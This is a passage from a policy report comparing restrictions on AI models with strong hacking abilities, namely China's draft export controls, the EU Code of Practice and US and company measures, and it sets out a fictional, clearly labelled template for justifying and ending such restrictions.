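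A department that withdraws such an order should also explain why, because the next regulator would draw a different lesson from each possible reason. The danger may have been smaller than officials feared, the company may have added safeguards, or the order's drawbacks may have turned out to be too great.

### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, six of the AI entries would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, so the draft relies mostly on licensing. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) gives the details in English.

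The ministry's reason for the cyber entries resembles the argument for restriction in this report's opening. The ministry warns that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could misuse the technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to evade detection, if the tool meets certain thresholds and could attack sensitive systems. AI that helps people discover flaws, which defenders need, would require only a licence.

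The tests for large models fit that reason less well. A company would need a licence to export the weights or source code of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- training it took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on at least one measure.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that much computing. Only four Chinese models since mid-2024 had passed the second threshold, and none came from Z.ai. Size is easy for officials to measure, but both thresholds miss the most important model here, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Lambert considers as good at hacking as Mythos.

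The top-ten test could cover a model like GLM-5.3, but it is vague. The draft doesn't name an official ranking. Its measures include safety and how much people use a model, so a company might need a licence because its product is popular or unusually safe. A relative ranking is also a strange way to define danger, because if 20 models could shut down a hospital, ten of them might not need a licence.

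Exemptions further weaken the draft as a defence against attackers. Technology already in the public domain is exempt. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models over the internet, which is sensible because the developer can watch for misuse and ban the user. Restricted AI technology that a company wants to make open-source would get an automatic licence, almost immediately according to the commerce ministry's published answers. This exemption is harder to reconcile with the stated worry, because a published model is available to every non-state actor.

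The exemptions make more sense if the main purpose is to protect China's industrial lead. In ChinaTalk's view, the rules on large models and chips are primarily about intellectual property, and those on cyber tools about state security. The wider list supports that reading, since it includes solar-panel production and gene therapy. Alongside rules that protect commercial know-how, it also bans the export of techniques for gain-of-function work on pathogens.

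The ministry promises to remove technologies from the list when they are outdated or no longer advanced, which reflects the same purpose. This makes sense for a control meant to preserve a lead, because there is nothing to protect once rivals have something better. But it is the wrong rule for attack tools, because a three-year-old program for writing exploits may be far behind the best and still produce exploits that work on every unpatched pump.

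Companies have mostly complied so far. Since 16 October they have had to register exports of the listed technologies, even though the list is still a draft. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule is final. A regulator can avoid causing such a rush by exempting only technology that was public on the day it announced the restriction. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the rules were still in draft that month.

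### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with asymmetry more directly than the other measures. Appendix 1 lists asymmetric impact among the features that help make a risk systemic, along with how fast the harm happens and how hard it is to reverse. It also lists the offence-defence balance among the things that can increase risk, including how many malicious people might misuse the model and how capable and motivated they are.

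A company that signs the code's safety chapter has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests its most capable models for several dangers, including cyber attack and help with biological weapons, and adds safeguards where necessary. It sends a report to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company has to take further action, which can mean limiting access to the model or withholding it.

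Unlike the official control lists, the code makes companies consider the balance between attack and defence. But it does not specify how to measure that balance or what result would justify a restriction. One company might check only whether a defence exists, another might count how many hospitals have installed it, and both could reasonably say they had followed the code.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that offer such models in the EU must comply with the law behind it, the EU's AI Act. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets its duties. If a company breaks the rules, the European Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and demand that it restrict or withdraw a model.

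The law also gives companies much more opportunity to object than a developer gets when the NSA labels its model. A company can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk even though it passes the threshold for computing power. If the Commission has designated a model on other grounds, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons. The EU's courts can review fines, and the Commission must publish a list of models that count as systemic risks.

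### The measures compared

| Measure | Stated reason | Test | Who decides | Appeal | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Safeguards too weak to prevent serious misuse | The company's own assessment | Anthropic | No outside body | Better safeguards |
| Daybreak | Defenders need skills that are too risky to give everyone | Vetting of users | OpenAI | No outside body | No date set |
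| Executive Order 14409 | National security; stronger cyber defence | Classified cyber benchmark | NSA director, after consulting other agencies | None known for the label; access is voluntary | Up to 30 days for each model |
| Commerce letter, June 2026 | National security | Users' nationality | Commerce Department | Very limited review by courts | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| China's draft list | Misuse by non-state actors; national security | Function, size or world ranking | Commerce and science ministries | Public comment on the draft | Removal of outdated technology |
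| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | Systemic risk | Companies' tests for listed dangers | Companies, with Commission oversight | Objection to the Commission; review by EU courts | Reassessment if there are new reasons |

None of these measures ends when defenders are ready. The American review has the clearest time limit, but officials chose 30 days to avoid slowing companies down, not because anyone expected hospitals to need that long. Project Glasswing has the best reason for its choice of users but leaves the decision to one company. The European system offers the best way to object.

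### What a sound justification contains

Anyone who proposes a restriction should be able to set out the case for it in a page or two. The table gives an example for a fictional model that is very good at taking over water pump controllers. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Criminal gangs could use the model to shut down small water companies and demand a ransom |
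| Uplift | In a trial, 30 of 100 ordinary programmers took over a copy of a pumping network with the model, against 4 of 100 with the best open-weight model |
| Defence lag | Manufacturers need two months to write repairs; nine in ten water companies will have them installed after eight |
| How long it will hold | Testers expect an open-weight equivalent in five to eight months |
| Form | Vetted access for manufacturers, water companies and their IT contractors; for everyone else, a version that refuses this kind of task |
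| Cost to lawful users | About 300 researchers will have to apply; the agency answers within five working days |
| Decision and appeal | The national cybersecurity agency decides and publishes its reasons; a tribunal hears appeals within two weeks |
| Review date | Three months after the decision; the restriction lapses unless the agency renews it |
| Trigger for release | Nine in ten water companies have installed the repair, or an open-weight model matches this one in independent tests |

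The companies need eight months to install the repairs, but the restriction may hold for only five. Unless the agency planned for this gap, many companies would still be exposed when the open-weight model arrived. The agency could pay for engineers to install the repairs faster, or tell the slowest companies to disconnect their pumps from the internet before month five.

The agency should review a restriction well before it is likely to stop working. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months on cyber tasks, so three months is a reasonable interval between reviews of a restriction on a closed model. If the restriction lapses unless the agency renews it, the people who want to keep it have to justify it. Otherwise a temporary rule can last for years because nobody has time to remove it, as the encryption limits did while computers got faster.

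Attackers can plan for a fixed date too, so the date should trigger a review rather than an automatic release of the model. If most water companies are still exposed after three months but are installing repairs quickly, the agency has good grounds to renew the restriction. If they have made no progress, the agency should ask why more time would help before it renews, because the restriction will continue to burden researchers.

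The two triggers in the example call for different responses. When nine in ten companies have the repair, the danger is smaller and the developer can offer the capability more widely. When an open-weight model matches the restricted one, the danger remains, but the restriction no longer keeps the capability from anyone who can run the open model. The agency should then widen defenders' access at once, because they face attackers with the same tool. The developer can still monitor its own users and ban criminals, since this burdens honest customers little and some criminals are too lazy or unskilled to set up their own model.

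An independent tester should decide whether either trigger has occurred. The developer has a commercial interest in declaring the danger over, and the agency may not want to admit that its restriction has stopped working. Testers can measure whether an open-weight model matches a closed one, as AISI already does. Counting repaired pumps is harder, but the agency could check a random sample of 100 water companies each month. If 90 had made the repair, the true share across all companies would probably be between about 83 and 95 per cent, which is precise enough for the decision.

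Restrictions on biological information need different conditions for ending than restrictions on cybersecurity, because software makers can repair a flaw, but there may never be a vaccine against every pathogen that a model could help someone make. A biological restriction that ends only when defenders are ready could therefore last indefinitely. That is tolerable if the filter blocks only a narrow set of answers that few people need, scientists can get access, and somebody reviews the filter each year. The review should check whether the blocked answers still add anything to what is freely available, and how many legitimate requests the filter refused.
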